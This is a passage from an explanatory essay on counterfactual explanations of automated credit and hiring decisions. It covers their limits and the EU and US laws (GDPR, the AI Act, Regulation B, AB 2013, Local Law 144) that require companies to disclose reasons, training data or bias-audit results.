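| One missed payment instead of two | 3 | 35% |

To decide which change is smallest, the lender has to compare dollars of debt with dollars of income and numbers of payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of past borrowers from the median borrower:

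d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, and k runs over the inputs. If the MAD is $6,000 for debts and $8,000 for income, the change in debts has a size of 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.5 and the change in income 5,000 / 8,000 = 0.63, so the lender would report the debts. If incomes varied more, with a MAD of $12,000, it would report the income. The formula does not work for missed payments if more than half of past borrowers missed none, because the MAD is then zero. The lender would have to choose another scale, which could affect which change it reports to the applicant.

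With a larger model, a computer can search for the x′ that minimises this sum:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application, y′ is the score the applicant would need, and λ sets how much it matters to reach that score. The computer starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the sum, raising λ until the score is close enough to y′. This is like training in reverse, since the model stays fixed and the application changes.

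The applicant would then learn only that she would have got the loan if her debts had been $15,000. This is true, and she can act on it. But if one of her missed payments was the bank's mistake, and correcting it would have reversed the decision, she would not find that out from an explanation that doesn't mention missed payments. An explanation that helps someone change the next result can therefore be useless for contesting this one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would help here.

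The advice can also go out of date. If the lender replaces its model before she reapplies, owing $15,000 may no longer be enough. Some advice is also hard to follow. In one of Wachter and colleagues' examples, the explanation of a diabetes risk score is that a woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3, but she cannot directly choose her insulin level.

They also applied the method to a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. When they didn't adjust for the inputs' different scales, one counterfactual raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the MAD formula, the counterfactuals for the three white students they list changed only the exam score. Those for the two Black students changed the exam score and also changed their race to white. This is good evidence that being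 Black lowered their predicted grades. A university that wanted to hide this could have kept race fixed in the search and reported a different counterfactual that was just as true.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 lay people on what they could and could not learn from four kinds of explanation. Participants understood counterfactuals less well than lists of the most important inputs, but were also less likely to read too much into them. The applicant, for example, might wrongly assume that the inputs in a counterfactual are the ones that matter most, and conclude that her missed payments were irrelevant.

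In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) asked lay people to rate six styles of explanation in scenarios such as a bank refusing a retired woman a loan to renovate her home. Preferences depended on the person and the situation, and explanations that compared the decision with an alternative were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand. Neither experiment measured whether anyone could use an explanation to get a wrong decision reversed.

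### Which law requires what

The main laws in Europe and the United States take different routes:

| Law | What companies must show | Who sees it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | How an automated decision used someone's data | The person, on request | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of a decision | The person, on request | Unclear before December 2027 |
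| US Regulation B | The main reasons for refusing credit | The refused applicant | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | How developers of high-risk systems chose and checked their data | Mainly regulators | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of what a general-purpose model learned from | The public | Since August 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | A description of the data behind a generative AI system | The public | Since January 2026 |
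| New York City's Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group | The public | Enforced since July 2023 |

The first three concern the model and its decisions, the next three the training data, and the last one results.

### Reasons for one decision

A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested her credit was very good. It argued that the rest was a trade secret. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated decision.

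An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had wanted the agency to hand over its mathematical formula, among other things. The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to explain the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation. The judgment superseded that reading of the law but supported their proposal to use counterfactual explanations.

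Unusually, the woman could tell that something was wrong, because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. If the agency had sent her a plausible but false reason, she could not have known it was false. A right to an explanation therefore requires someone who can check the explanation against the system.

This part of the GDPR covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is broader in that it covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It can therefore apply when a loan officer makes the final decision using a credit score, since the Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

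Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore questioned how much the article adds to the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC also reads it as not applying where the GDPR's right does. On that reading, Article 86 matters most for decisions in which a person takes part.

It is hard to determine whether Article 86 currently applies. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the rules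 for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that, until they apply, it has no high-risk system to explain.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that introduces a model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid these duties indefinitely, which gives it a reason to keep the old model even when a better one is available.

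BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) warns that Article 86 could become a formality unless the EU issues clear guidelines. BEUC wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request and to reveal problems such as biased data or poor validation, so that people can complain to a regulator. This would require much more than a list of reasons, since a self-employed applicant, for example, would also need to know that the lender had only 50 borrowers like her.

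American lenders have had to give reasons for far longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to issue an adverse-action notice. According to guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the decision and accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. The bureau does not accept an uninterpretable model as an excuse, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026).

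The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lets lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Her notice might list debts, missed payments and income. She would see that missed payments mattered, check her file and find the bank's mistake. But she would not learn that repaying $3,000 of her debts would also have been enough for approval. The lender should send this counterfactual with the notice, to help her both contest the decision and change the next one.

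### Descriptions of the training data

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of information in a dataset explanation. Developers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their data came from and how they prepared it, check it for biases and gaps, and make sure it adequately represents the people the system will assess. A self-employed applicant would like to know this, but the details go into technical documentation that only regulators can demand. Organisations that buy the system receive some information about the data where appropriate.

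The public gets more information about large AI models than about credit models. Under Article 53(1)(d), developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training data. According to the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, this duty has applied since August 2025, and the provision on fines for these developers since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

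The European Commission published a template for training-data summaries in July 2025. Developers use it to describe the size and type of the data, list the main public datasets, and report whether they used licensed material, users' data or text generated by other models. For text collected from the web, they name the largest sources, generally the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal material.

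California's AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish similar information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the period in which they collected the data, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law requires a high-level summary, and developers can give the number of data points as a range.

A newspaper could use these documents to find out whether a developer had copied its website, but a borrower who was refused a loan could do little with them. If her lender uses a weighted sum or a points table, neither law covers it, because the model is neither general-purpose nor generative. If the lender uses a language model to read application forms, she could look up which websites the model learned from, but not how it treats self-employed people. The summaries are also hard to verify, because only someone with access to the data can tell whether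 an entry is missing.

### Results that companies must publish

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers can use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit in the past year and they have published a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit compares selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Candidates can easily understand the ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it. The law also does not require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees. A useless tool that chose people at random would have impact ratios close to 1.

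For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered by the law, and has nothing to publish if it decides the tool does not. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

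In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and the operators failed to direct three quarters of the calls to the right place. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss most violations, because a rejected candidate who has never heard of the tool is unlikely to complain about it.

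American lending law now gives less weight to results. Under the old Regulation B, a gap in refusal rates between black and white applicants with similar finances could support a discrimination claim even if nobody intended it, unless the lender had an adequate business justification and no alternative that discriminated less. The CFPB removed this "effects test" with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), a critical account from consumer lawyers, applicants now have to prove that the lender intentionally treated them differently.

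Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that the old standard still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and advises lenders to keep analysing their results. Where only the new standard applies, tests that change one detail become more valuable because, unlike overall refusal rates, they can show that the system itself treats people differently.

Results can also create a duty to explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe areas of American law, such as jury selection and housing, in which statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to justify them. The statistics give reason to suspect an error, which the explanation then addresses. This order is sensible because decisions about many applicants can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could have seen.

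### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies often refuse to disclose their models, claiming trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may never see the model, but the authority or court can check whether the company's explanation matches it.

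The main obstacle to showing training data is other people's privacy. The Viennese expert also wanted a list of the agency's scores from the six months before and after the woman's, to check that the agency had used the same rule for everybody. Those scores concerned other people, and the judges applied the same procedure to them as to trade secrets. A lender that justified a refusal by showing similar past loans would face this problem every time. Removing the names may not be enough, since neighbours could recognise the only self-employed baker in town who defaulted in 2021.

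A description of the whole dataset is safer, as long as the groups in it are not too small. Developers of large language models also treat their choice of data as a commercial secret, which is one reason the EU asks them for a summary instead of a full list.

According to Wachter and colleagues, a major advantage of counterfactual explanations is that they reveal no one else's data and little about the model. This holds for one letter to a refused applicant, but not necessarily for many letters combined. If a lender uses a weighted sum of ten inputs, the line between acceptance and refusal has ten adjustable numbers. Ten applicants whose letters describe different points exactly on that line could, in principle, pool them and work out the whole rule. Fraudsters could do the same, which might be a reason to round the figures, though rounding would make the letters less precise.

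Overall results reveal the least about companies and borrowers, but testing for discrimination requires information that companies are often not allowed to collect. A European lender cannot compare refusal rates by ethnicity without knowing its applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European Union's 2026 amendment made these tests easier by allowing developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must keep the data secure, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require most of them to run these tests, so a lender that does not want to know whether its decisions are biased can still avoid testing them.

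### What an experiment could settle

Researchers could test which disclosures help people contest decisions by having several lenders randomly send refused applicants a list of reasons, a counterfactual, or both. Independent reviewers would then check every file for mistakes that changed the decision. The main measure would be the share of people with such a mistake who get it corrected. If that share were 20% with one letter and 40% with another, researchers would need about 80 people with such a mistake in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one refusal in twenty contained such a mistake, each group would need about 1,600 refused applicants.

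The researchers could also check whether applicants who followed the advice in a counterfactual got a loan the next time, and whether they repaid it. If they got loans but defaulted as often as before, the advice would have helped them get the model's approval without making them safer borrowers. A similar comparison between cities or states could show whether employers publish more audits in response to inspections than in response to complaints.

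No experiment can determine how much accuracy a lender should give up to provide better reasons, or whether a company's secrets should outweigh an applicant's wish to check its work. People can agree on the results and still disagree about what the lender owes the applicant. The European judges said the GDPR's right is mainly meant to let people respond to a decision and contest it. On that view, there would be much less reason to send the letters if they helped nobody, because the files hardly ever contained mistakes and nobody could change the details that mattered. Górski would still require them, since he thinks a lender that refuses someone must show that it was entitled to do so. A counterfactual cannot show this, because a statement such as "If you had been 40, we would have accepted you" may accurately explain an unlawful decision.
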